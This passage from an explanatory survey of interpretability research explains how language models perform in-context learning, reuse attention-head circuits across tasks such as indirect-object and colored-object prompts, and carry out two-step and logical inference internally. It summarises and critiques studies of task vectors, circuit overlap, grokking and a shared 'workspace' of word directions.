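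The change from the general strategy to recall is the reverse of grokking in modular addition, where both methods fit the training data perfectly. In these experiments, recall has an advantage because the training loss doesn't reward the ability to learn new tasks, which the test measures. A model can therefore lose its general learning ability with more training on a limited set of tasks.

Raventós and colleagues concluded that, with enough training tasks, more training keeps moving a transformer toward the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this because they found a slow drift toward recall even with many tasks. They add that it could take practically forever before recall takes over if the two strategies make nearly the same predictions. Both groups agree that the diversity of the training tasks matters and that more data can't substitute for it.

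### How language models differ from these transformers

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) questions, with good reason, whether these results apply to models trained on ordinary text. The regression transformers trained only on prompts made of examples, whereas internet text contains few passages in that format. Von Oswald and colleagues' main experiments also used linear attention and combined each input with its output in a single token. A language model uses softmax attention and has to find the inputs and outputs itself.

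Von Oswald and colleagues address some of these differences. When they put inputs and outputs in separate tokens, a two-layer transformer learned to copy each output next to its input in the first layer and to take one step of gradient descent in the second. This required softmax in the first layer. They also added MLP layers, which transform the inputs before the attention layer solves a linear problem. This let a transformer fit curves such as sine waves. When all the attention layers used softmax, the transformer still recognizably matched gradient descent, but less closely. They acknowledge that their results cover only small transformers and simple problems, and they expect gradient descent to explain only part of in-context learning.

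Shuffling the examples in a prompt could test whether a language model learns from them by a single step of gradient descent. That step sums over the examples, so their order should not affect the prediction. A changed prediction would rule out a single step, but not a version of gradient descent that updates the estimate after each example.

The threshold is also hard to apply to language. Raventós and colleagues suggest that text may be diverse enough for models to learn many new tasks from prompts. But they note it is unclear how to divide text into tasks, so nobody can tell whether a language model is above a threshold measured in tasks.

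A deeper difference is that the examples in a regression prompt contain all the information needed to estimate w. No learning algorithm could work out from the capitals of France and Japan that Egypt's capital is Cairo, so a language model must have learned that fact in training.

### Function vectors and task vectors

Experiments on pretrained models support the idea that examples select a task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model's computation often has two parts:

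task vector = θ(examples)

answer = f(new input, task vector)

The first part compresses the examples into one vector. The second part computes the answer from only that vector and the new input.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, located attention heads that carry such information. They used causal mediation analysis, a form of activation patching, on varied tasks and found that a few heads account for much of the effect. To extract a function vector for antonyms, a researcher runs the model on many prompts such as "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", averages these heads' outputs and combines them into one vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on the prompt "early:", which contains no examples, should then produce "late".

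The vectors had strong effects in the middle layers, and they also worked in ordinary sentences that looked nothing like the original prompts. This is better evidence for a shared representation of the task than a probe could give, because the vectors change what the model does.

Function vectors often contain information about which answers are possible, but Todd and colleagues found that this information alone was not enough to reconstruct them. For example, a vector that only favored city names would not distinguish a country's capital from its largest city. Todd and colleagues could also combine tasks by adding vectors, but only to some extent, so if a model has no single vector for a complex task, adding the vectors for its parts may fail. Hendel and colleagues found the two-part structure often, but not in every case.

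Another important test is whether a vector works on every input the task applies to. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) connects this to systematicity, the ability to apply a known operation to any suitable input. A vector that makes the model produce antonyms for common adjectives but not rare ones might only activate memorized pairs.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

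*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares the heads that carry function vectors with induction heads in models including GPT-2 and versions of Pythia with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. It concludes that the two are distinct mechanisms with important correlations. Both types can therefore contribute to the same few-shot task, and a researcher who removes heads of one type has to check whether any also belong to the other.

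The ablations in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* also separate the two types. Şahin and colleagues' model learned few-shot tasks with only weak induction heads.

### Learning a new rule or selecting a known task

The existence of a task vector does not show that a model is selecting a known task. In linear regression, the weight vector w also summarizes the examples, and Akyürek and colleagues could read it from their model's activations. A regression transformer calculates w from the examples and can arrive at values it never encountered in training, whereas a vector for "give the capital" only has to activate knowledge the model already has.

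The clearest test would use rules that a language model can't have encountered, with new inputs whose answers don't appear among the examples. If the model succeeded, it must have learned the rule from the prompt. Assigning random labels to familiar objects is not enough, because an induction head can match a repeated object to its label without learning any rule.

The evidence so far supports a general learning rule in small transformers, within the narrow class of problems they were trained on. In pretrained models, the best-supported general mechanism identifies the task and passes it to later layers. Improving this mechanism could raise few-shot accuracy on many tasks at once. The gain would be largest on tasks that the model can already perform but fails to recognize from examples. The improvement would not supply facts missing from the training data, such as a country's capital.

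## Two tasks on one circuit: indirect objects and colored objects

Induction heads and function-vector heads each do one job in many tasks. But most tasks take several jobs in a row, and a model might use a separate chain of components for each task, even if those chains overlap a little. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) describe the worst case for interpretability, in which a model handles every task in its own way and knowing the circuit for each task is no more useful than having the whole model. They therefore compared the circuits for two tasks that look quite different, one in which the model completes a sentence with a person's name and one in which it gives the color of an object. They used GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer.

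### Choosing between two names

In one of the name prompts, Matthew and Robert have fun at the school, and the prompt ends with "Robert gave a ring to". The right continuation is "Matthew", the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 Medium ranked the correct name above the other in all 1,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues worked out in 2022 how GPT-2 Small does this task, and Merullo and colleagues found the same steps in GPT-2 Medium.

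The model finds the indirect object by elimination. At the second "Robert", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. Inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 bring this information to the last position, where it reduces the attention that later heads, called mover heads, give to "Robert". Mover heads raise the logit of any name they attend to, so they mostly copy "Matthew".

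A negative mover head in layer 19 attends to the second "Robert" and lowers its logit, the opposite of what a mover head does. It affects the result more than any other head. GPT-2 Small also has negative mover heads, but they attend to all the names. Wang and colleagues interpret them as a way to avoid large losses from overconfident predictions.

Merullo and colleagues traced the circuit backward by path patching, pairing each prompt with one in which Matthew gives the ring, so the answer is "Robert". They identified the mover heads with patches that reached only the logits, then the inhibition heads with patches that reached only the mover heads' queries, which determine where those heads attend. Finally, they examined what the inhibition heads copy and found the duplicate-token and induction heads. They patched only attention heads, so their circuit contains no MLP layers.

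### Choosing among three colors

A color prompt begins with a solved example. It then lists, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colors on the list, but it picks the right one only 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three.

The circuit has the same general plan as the one for names:

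| Step | Names | Colors |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | "Robert" | "pencil" |
| Use it to direct attention | Inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from "Robert" | Content gatherer heads steer the mover heads toward "blue" |
| Copy a word | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Mover heads copy "blue" |

In the indirect object task, the repeated name is the wrong answer, whereas in the colored objects task, the repeated object shows which color is right. The content gatherer heads attend from the last position to the question, mainly to "pencil" and "color", and bring information about the object to the place where the model has to answer.

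Merullo and colleagues tested this role by preventing three content gatherer heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35 percent, about what choosing one of the three colors at random would give. Doing the same to random heads from these layers left accuracy at 49.9 percent. Blocking only the attention to "pencil" was enough to cause the drop, but blocking the attention to "color" was not, perhaps because the solved example already shows that the answer is a color.

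### How much the circuits share

Merullo and colleagues took the 2 percent of heads with the largest effects at each stage of the search. The two circuits together contain 32 such heads, and 25 of them (78 percent) belong to both. The other seven are the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, which matter only for names, and three content gatherer heads, which matter only for colors. The shared heads also have the same roles in both tasks. For example, two of the strongest mover heads for names together contribute about 41 percent of the correct color's lead over a wrong one.

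For comparison with the 78 percent overlap, the researchers also traced circuits for two tasks they expected to work differently. In one, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Of the 18 components in this circuit, 4 also appear in the color circuit and 3 in the name circuit. In the other task, the model names a country's capital. Of the 16 components in that circuit, 4 appear in both the color and name circuits, all of them mover heads. These overlaps are only 7 to 10 percent when calculated in the same way as the 78 percent.

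The high overlap is therefore not a general property of GPT-2 Medium's circuits. It also isn't typical of pairs of tasks, because Merullo and colleagues chose the color task after noticing that it seemed to need a strategy similar to the one for indirect objects. The capital task shows a more limited kind of reuse. Early MLP layers add information about the country at the country's position, and mover heads then copy the capital from there, although the capital's name isn't in the prompt.

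The overlap also depends on model size. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads that most affect the logits in each task. The name and color tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in the larger GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, four of the name heads also behaved as mover heads on the color task, and a fifth behaved as a negative mover head. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks may use the same algorithm even when their most influential heads differ.

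### Repairing the color circuit

On the color task, the inhibition heads attend to the colors on the list and to the answer of the solved example, but they don't attend more to the wrong colors than to the right one. Replacing their output with their output from another prompt increased the model's preference for the correct answer by 1 to 3 percent. The negative mover head usually puts less than 5 percent of its attention on these color words and most of the rest on the first token of the prompt.

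Merullo and colleagues reasoned that these four heads would help if they attended to the right places. At the last position, they set the heads' attention by hand so that half went to each of the two wrong colors, "black" and "yellow" in the pencil question.

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

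The repair caused no new mistakes, and it changed the mover heads as expected from the name circuit. Adjusting the inhibition heads reduced the mover heads' attention to the wrong colors by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while their attention to the right color stayed high or rose. The mover heads' contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled, and the heads that had contributed most before the repair tended to gain the most (correlation 0.69).

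This is good evidence that the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works for colors as well as names. It is stronger evidence than an overlap between the two circuits, because the researchers used one task to predict what an intervention would do in the other. Inhibition head 12.3 also affects the logits directly, but not enough to explain the improvement.

The researchers used the correct answers to decide where the heads should attend, which makes the jump in accuracy less impressive. GPT-2 Medium already narrowed the choice to three colors, and the intervention marked two of them as wrong. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so the 78.1 percent accuracy from intervening on that head alone is weak evidence of a shared circuit. The experiment doesn't show that the model could determine which colors to suppress without the intervention. The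 rule from the name task wouldn't help, since the wrong colors don't occur twice.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that information about which object the question refers to may reach the inhibition heads too late. The content gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the information may still be incomplete when the inhibition heads run. A deeper model might have more inhibition heads in later layers. If this explanation is right, a model can contain a mechanism that would help with a task but can't yet be used for it. Connecting the mechanism to that task could sharply raise accuracy without the model learning a new way to copy or suppress words.

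### Sequences and string edits

In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) found that GPT-2 Small uses shared circuits for tasks that are more obviously alike, namely continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. In one prompt, people are born in February, March and April, and the model should predict "May" as the next person's birth month. The researchers compared this prompt with ones that had the months in random order, to isolate the parts of the model that handle the sequence.

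The same components mattered in all three tasks. Head 4.4 (head 4 in layer 4) detects neighboring members of a sequence. In a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order, it linked the months to one another but did not link the numerals. Head 7.11 attends to the most recent members, and head 9.1 attends mostly to the last one. Removing any of these heads reduced performance by 28 to 73 percent, depending on the head and the task. Removing the MLP in layer 9, which Lan and colleagues think calculates the next member, reduced it by more than 90 percent.

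Gould and colleagues found in concurrent work that some attention heads, called successor heads, turn a token into the next one in a natural order, such as "March" into "April". Lan and colleagues show that such a head isn't enough to continue a sequence in a prompt, because the model must first recognize the sequence and find its last member. Their circuit performs these steps and is good evidence that the model uses some of the same heads for numerals and months. The evidence of sharing is weaker for the MLP layer, where the model could use different neurons for months and numerals.

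Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, looked for sharing among much smaller parts. They trained a transformer with 58 million weights on ten ways of editing a string of symbols. For example, "copy" leaves the string as it is, "echo" repeats its last symbol, and "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols. To find each circuit, they trained a mask that keeps or removes individual activations, using a loss with two parts:

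loss = difference from the full model's predictions + λ × size of the circuit

The constant λ sets how strongly the search favors small circuits. When the researchers tested this method on transformers they had built to follow known procedures, it recovered every neuron in the circuits.

Mondorf and colleagues then ran the circuit for one edit on the task for another. The circuits for echo, swap and repeating a whole string also did well at copying, which makes sense because all three edits involve copying. But two edits often produce the same symbols at most positions, so a high average score can be misleading. They therefore also scored the circuits on only the positions where the correct outputs differ. For the copy circuit on the echo task, this is the extra symbol at the end.

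They also report that they could combine circuits to perform edits that neither circuit could do alone, as one would expect if the network builds complex operations from simpler ones. However, the network had been trained only on these edits and their combinations, which reward reuse far more directly than ordinary text does.

Another approach is to choose the heads on one task and keep them fixed for the next. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M sequences of the letters B and C in different proportions and looked for heads through which the proportions affected the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then gave the model 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other.

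Removing eight heads chosen only on the letter sequences lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence from Nainani and colleagues that components also recur across variants of a prompt. In their own results, such reuse was limited, since heads chosen for one arrangement of the letters sometimes reproduced the effect of the proportions in another arrangement well, but sometimes made the match worse than no intervention.

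### The overlap between unrelated tasks

Li and Subramani pose the strongest challenge to these findings. They argue that a shared component may be part of a shared algorithm or may be something the model needs for every task. Their six tasks, which range from addition to science questions, include the indirect-object task and a multiple-choice question about the colors of objects. The component circuits for these tasks overlapped by an average of 0.56, and they found little sign that a circuit mattered more for its own task than for the others.

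The overlap results partly from how many components a circuit may contain. In the two Gemma 2 models, a circuit with a tenth of the components has 24. Almost all of those the attribution method chose were MLP layers, and each model has only 26 MLP layers. If two circuits each consisted of 24 of these layers, they would share at least 22, which gives an overlap of 0.85 even for tasks with nothing in common. The Gemma 2 circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical.

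This can't explain all of the overlap. In the Llama and Qwen models, attention heads made up about half to three quarters of each circuit, and the average overlap was still between 0.45 and 0.49. The result also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. Disabling a task's own circuit this way did only 1.6 percentage points more damage than disabling other tasks' circuits, compared with 0.7 points when they used zeros.

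The choice of attribution method matters more. Li and Subramani's two methods produced circuits for the same task that overlapped less than the main method's circuits for different tasks. The second method also found less sharing across tasks, and with its circuits, ablating a task's own circuit did 5.4 points more damage than ablating another task's. The overlap of 0.56 therefore depends partly on the method, and researchers can't compare it directly with an overlap from another study.

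Li and Subramani criticize the studies of names and colors, sequences, and string edits. Their criticism applies most clearly to the MLP layer in the sequence circuit. Merullo and colleagues compared their main tasks with less similar ones, and the components those main tasks share are attention heads with known roles, not MLP layers. The string-edit circuits consist of single activations, so large components can't explain their overlap. But all ten edits are related, so that study has no unrelated task for comparison.

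### The addition exception

If two tasks share general-purpose components, the components found in only one task's circuit might be what distinguishes the tasks. To test this, Li and Subramani divided each pair of circuits into shared components and those unique to one circuit. For this experiment, they counted a component only if it appeared in the circuit for every example of a task.

For five of the six tasks, removing the shared components hurt performance the most. Removing the components found only in one task's circuit hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on that task, or more. Li and Subramani suspect that many of these task-specific components are either noise from the attribution method or useful but not sufficient on their own.

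Addition was the exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit cut the models' accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks. Some whole components in these models evidently matter much more for addition than for the other five tasks. This fits the experiments on Llama 3, in which a few heads bring the numbers to the last position and later layers turn them into an answer. The removal result doesn't show whether these components carry out one procedure or many narrow rules.

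### Why the important neurons change between examples

The neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to their tasks but varied greatly between examples. This variation could come from different narrow rules for each example, or from a general procedure that involves different neurons each time because it processes different content.

For the indirect-object task, Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe a model's activations with a small number of active features at a time. They identified 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples. Removing all of them left the model's accuracy at 100 percent. When they instead removed the tenth of the features that mattered most for each example, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

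Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change between examples. This is compatible with the circuit in GPT-2 Medium, because a mover head can use the same weights to copy "Matthew" in one sentence and "Alice" in another, even though the two names have different features. A search for features or neurons that are active in every example would miss this shared copying mechanism.

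Addition again stood out in the same model. On average, 41 percent of the features in an addition example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples, compared with 4 percent of the neurons, so features can reveal regularity that is hard to see in neurons. Across all six tasks, however, the averages were only 17.3 percent for features and 9.4 percent for neurons. The features were about as task-specific as the neurons, although the feature circuits had only about a tenth as many parts.

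Neurons specific to one task don't prove that the task has its own algorithm. Neurons that respond to numbers are important for addition because its inputs and answers are numbers. If the model used the same procedure for names, it would still need other neurons to represent them. Studying large components can hide differences between algorithms, while studying single neurons can make one algorithm look like many.

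### Shared infrastructure or reusable operations

Li and Subramani discuss two main interpretations of the overlap. The shared components may do basic processing that any task needs, such as turning tokens into useful representations, adjusting positional information or retrieving stored knowledge. Or they may carry out reusable operations, such as finding a relevant word and linking it to another.

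Most of the evidence favors the view that the shared components are infrastructure. Most of the components that all six circuits share in Llama 3.2 3B are MLP layers, and the study does not determine what these layers do. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through training and found that components recurred most consistently across examples during the first 32 billion tokens, when the model still scored near chance on addition, the science questions and the color questions. Components that recur in most examples therefore don't necessarily show that the model has learned a method for the task.

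The three shared attention heads in Llama 3.2 3B fit both interpretations. One sends 76 percent of its attention from the last position to the beginning-of-text marker, a common pattern in heads that are contributing nothing. Another sends 74 percent to the body of the prompt. It puts 34 percent on the digits in addition problems, 47 percent on the truth values in logic problems and 47 percent on the names in indirect-object sentences. The third attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions more than most heads do.

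The head that attends to digits, truth values and names may well perform a reusable operation that gathers the words a task depends on. But Li and Subramani examined only 16 prompts per task, and they measured where the head attends, not how the model uses the information the head copies. If later layers use that information in unrelated ways, the tasks share a step but not a complete algorithm.

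Both interpretations can be true of the same circuit. In GPT-2 Medium, the mover heads are reusable, since they copy names, colors and capitals. The parts of the circuit that determine what to copy are much more specific. A general operation may therefore be of little use on a new task until the model learns when and where to apply it.

### Testing for a shared function

Comparison with unrelated tasks can help separate infrastructure from a more specific shared mechanism. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to study language models that grade texts. These models can contradict themselves when the answer format changes. Gemma-3-12B, for example, rated the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

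The researchers traced one circuit for ratings and another for yes-or-no answers or other labels. The two circuits share a part that the researchers call the latent evaluator, which they think forms a judgment that other components then translate into the required format. They found such shared parts in five models, across tasks such as judging grammar, comparing sentence meanings and rating reviews.

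Shared parts could also be a bottleneck for many abilities, a possibility for which Feldhus and colleagues cite Hanna and colleagues (2026). They therefore removed the latent evaluator and tested the models on factual questions. As a control, they removed an equal number of randomly chosen heads and MLP layers. These are the results on questions about clinical knowledge:

| Model | Accuracy before removal | Latent evaluator removed | Random components removed |
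|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80.0% |

Removing the latent evaluator made the models' judgments collapse. In four models, it damaged factual knowledge no more than removing random components did, so Feldhus and colleagues call these models modular. Gemma-3-12B lost much more factual knowledge than it did when random components were removed, which suggests that its shared components also retrieve facts or do other general work.

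The term "modular" is too strong for some of the other models. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each lost about 30 percentage points on the clinical questions. Random removal did even more damage, but that comparison is weak because some layers are essential for almost everything, and a random selection can include one of them. In Qwen2.5-14B, the results of three random removals had a standard deviation of 31 points. The evidence for a separate evaluator is better in the two largest models, which kept nearly all of their factual knowledge when it was removed.

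Even a mechanism used only for related tasks might do something different in each. To show that two tasks share an algorithm, researchers would need to identify an intermediate result in one, transfer it to the other and predict the new answer. For example, they could take the information that a content gatherer head supplies about "pencil" and insert it into a different task that requires finding an object's property. If the model then gave the pencil's property instead of another object's, the head would be supplying the same kind of information in both tasks. The repair of the color circuit comes close to such a test, but the researchers specified where the heads should attend instead of transferring a result the model had computed.

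The test should also use new words and include unrelated tasks that the intervention should not affect. In large models, it should look for heads with the same function even if they are not the same heads, as in GPT-2 XL. A training experiment could then establish whether sharing affects how abilities develop. For instance, researchers could train a model only on the name task and check whether its mover heads become better at copying colors. If they did, color accuracy should improve most on questions where the model already attends to the right object but copies its color too weakly.

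## Multi-step inference inside the model: two-hop facts, variables and logic

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" without writing out intermediate steps, a model has to produce "Austin" in a single forward pass. It could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it could have learned from similar sentences that "Dallas" and "capital" together go with "Austin". If it takes two steps, researchers should be able to replace the intermediate result, Texas, with another state and predict the new answer.

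Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals, while the features that favor naming a capital hardly changed. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

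The swap shows that the model uses the state to find the capital. But the graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Both paths favor the same answer, so a correct answer alone isn't enough to tell which one a model relies on.

### Why some two-step inferences fail on isolated facts

Nobody outside Anthropic knows which facts Claude saw together in training. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training small transformers on invented facts. The researchers created 2,000 entities and linked each to 20 others through random relations, which gave 40,000 single facts. They trained the models on all of these facts and on many two-step statements, which skip the entity in the middle, as the Dallas prompt skips Texas. They left 5 percent of the facts out of the two-step statements, so the models saw those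 facts only in isolation.

The eight-layer network fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps. Until then, its accuracy on new two-step statements never exceeded 9.2 percent, even when both facts had occurred in other two-step statements. Accuracy on these statements approached 100 percent after about 50 times as many training steps, another case of grokking. On two-step statements made from the isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million training steps.

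Wang and colleagues used patching and the logit lens to find out why. The lower layers look up the first fact, and by layer 5 the network represents the entity that links it to the second. The upper layers then look up the second fact. Early in training, the network already represented the linking entity but mostly answered from memorized combinations. The second lookup developed during grokking.

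Layers have separate weights, so the upper layers can't use a fact stored only in the lower ones. The network needs another copy, in the upper layers, of every fact it uses in the second step, and training only rewards making that copy if the fact has occurred as a second step. With isolated facts, the network still finds the right middle entity, but the upper layers don't contain the fact required for the second step.

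A second task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values for attributes such as age and trained a network to compare those values. The network can look up both values in parallel in its lower layers and compare them in its upper layers, so it needs to store each fact only once.

| | Two-step facts | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Where the network looks up the facts | One in the lower layers, one in the upper layers | Both in the lower layers |
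| New combinations of facts already used in inferences | Succeeds after grokking | Succeeds after grokking |
| Facts seen only in isolation | Fails | Succeeds after grokking |

The explanation also suggests a remedy, letting layers share weights. Wang and colleagues found that one such design improved two-step inference with isolated facts.

The two-step circuit develops because it requires less memorization than storing every statement separately. In the main experiment, the network trained on 7.2 two-step statements for each individual fact that it could use in them. Memorizing everything would mean storing about 314,000 items, while the circuit needs two copies of each individual fact, which is at most 80,000 items. A higher ratio of two-step statements to individual facts made generalization faster, but a larger dataset with the same ratio did not. Wang and colleagues therefore argue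 that the composition of the data matters, not a critical size. The two are hard to separate in modular addition, because with a fixed modulus every additional training sum also raises the number of sums per number.

The two-step circuit therefore works for any combination of facts that the network has stored in both its lower and upper layers, but it can't use a fact that is missing from the upper layers. Large language models may have stored more facts in both places because they encounter many facts in varied contexts, but the experiment can't show how many.

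### Tracking roles instead of words

Other inferences depend on facts in the prompt. Given "A is True, B is False", a model has to represent which value belongs to which letter. Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that language models do this with binding ID vectors, which mark an entity and its attribute as belonging together. In a simplified version, the model adds one tag to "A" and "True" and a different tag to "B" and "False". An attention head then finds the value of B by matching the second tag. Because the tags don't depend on the content, the same method would work for people and their jobs or for boxes and what is in them.

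In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms*, Yang and colleagues described in 2025 a related division of labor for abstract patterns. Suppose a prompt contains "zorp dack zorp" and "wug flim wug", followed by "pim tob". The answer is "pim", but an ordinary induction head can't find it, because "tob" has not occurred before. Yang and colleagues' account has three stages:

- Abstraction heads turn the words into roles according to how they relate to each other, so both examples become "first, second, first".
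- Symbolic induction heads continue the sequence of roles and predict "first".
- Retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the current line.

This would be a general algorithm as the term is used here, because it has ordered steps and applies to words the model has never seen in such a pattern. Its middle stage applies the induction rule to roles instead of tokens.

### Circuits for logic

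To solve a logic problem, a model must bind values to variables and then calculate with them. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 11 types of logical rule. The models had to complete prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is" without writing out any intermediate steps. Here "¬" means "not", and the answer is "True".

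The researchers removed the information about each part of the prompt, one layer at a time. The facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the final question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't just reflect the prompt's layout.

Patching also showed how a value reaches the expression. In the middle layers, the effect of changing "B is False" to "B is True" moved from the truth value to the letter "B". Chen and colleagues interpret this as the lookup that binding IDs make possible. The shift was weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral, so their measurements don't support their description of it as universal across their models. Harder problems depended more on the original truth values in late layers (correlation 0.45), perhaps because the models had to retrieve those values again.

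The stages show when a model uses the information but not how it evaluates "or". That step probably involves the MLP layers, whose calculations Chen and colleagues did not identify. A four-entry table can compute "or" for two inputs, so an orderly sequence of stages can still contain a small lookup table. The analysis also covers only prompts that a model answered correctly in both the original and the altered version. These make up about 75 percent of prompts for Qwen3-8B but less than 40 percent for Llama when the facts come first.

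*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies longer deductions that the model writes out step by step. At each step, the model must select a known fact, decide whether the step needs another and choose a rule to apply. It makes each choice within a forward pass, before it writes the corresponding token.

Nguyen and colleagues patched attention heads between pairs of prompts and found heads that serve several of these sub-steps. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three heads in layers 10 and 11 read facts, rules and the conditions of rules, and a head in layer 17 contributes to several decisions. In the Qwen models, it is mainly the decisions that share heads. Choosing a rule depends on fewer heads. In Llama, restoring a single head's output raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points.

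Removing about 3 percent of the heads, chosen for their effects on the three sub-steps, reduced the accuracy of the deduction steps to nearly zero in all four models. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. The selected heads also mattered on two established logic benchmarks. However, the researchers presented those problems in the same symbolic format, so the result doesn't show that the heads have the same function when problems are written in ordinary prose.

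The heads are also not specific to logic. Removing the heads for one sub-step lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, about as much as removing random heads. Removing the heads for all the sub-steps together lowered scores substantially more. Some of these heads may gather information for many tasks, like the shared heads in Llama 3.2 3B, which would explain why one head can serve several sub-steps.

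### A shared format for intermediate results

Each of the studies so far traces an intermediate result in one kind of task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a model passes on such results in the same form across different tasks. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is a refinement of the logit lens. It estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the stream at the last layer, at the same position and later ones:

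J = average of (change in final stream) / (change in stream at this layer)

word scores = softmax(unembedding × J × stream at this layer)

The formula leaves out a normalization step. The researchers average the matrix J over 1,000 texts to find directions that make the model more likely to say a word in general, not just in one context. Each single-token word in the vocabulary gets one such direction per layer. At any time, only about 25 of these directions are clearly active, and together they explain less than 10 percent of the variation in the residual stream.

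For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

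The "ant" direction might already contain some of the answer "6", in which case the swap could bypass the second step. The California features in the Dallas experiment have the same problem. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, as expected if the model uses the concept to compute the answer.

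The researchers also built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens and split each one into two parts. The part made of word directions explained only 10 to 15 percent of the representation's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the other part worked in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's word directions fixed.

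### Is the workspace a general mechanism?

Gurnee and colleagues call this set of directions a workspace, after a neuroscience theory in which many brain processes can read the same information. To test the comparison, they made the same swap in prompts containing different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It was most reliable for countries and least reliable for numbers, which the model may represent differently.

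These swaps show that several lookups can read the same representation of a country, but the lookups may not share a procedure. The model could store China's capital, language and continent as separate facts and retrieve each with different neurons. The workspace therefore looks more like a common format for passing results than a general algorithm for reasoning.

Some of the components that move these results seem to be general. Gurnee and colleagues identified 1 percent of the attention heads in the relevant layers as having weights especially suited to copying the word directions between positions. To test these heads, they inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model what it noticed. Removing the heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 percent, while removing random heads did not reduce it. On ordinary text, removing the selected heads changed the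 top prediction at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads.

Much of the model's other work doesn't depend on the workspace either. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language, it named Gabriel García Márquez. After they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, it named Victor Hugo. With the same replacement, it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. When they removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across many layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but scores on grammar, sentiment and multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. Translation and summarizing also got worse, so the model uses the workspace for more than logical inference.

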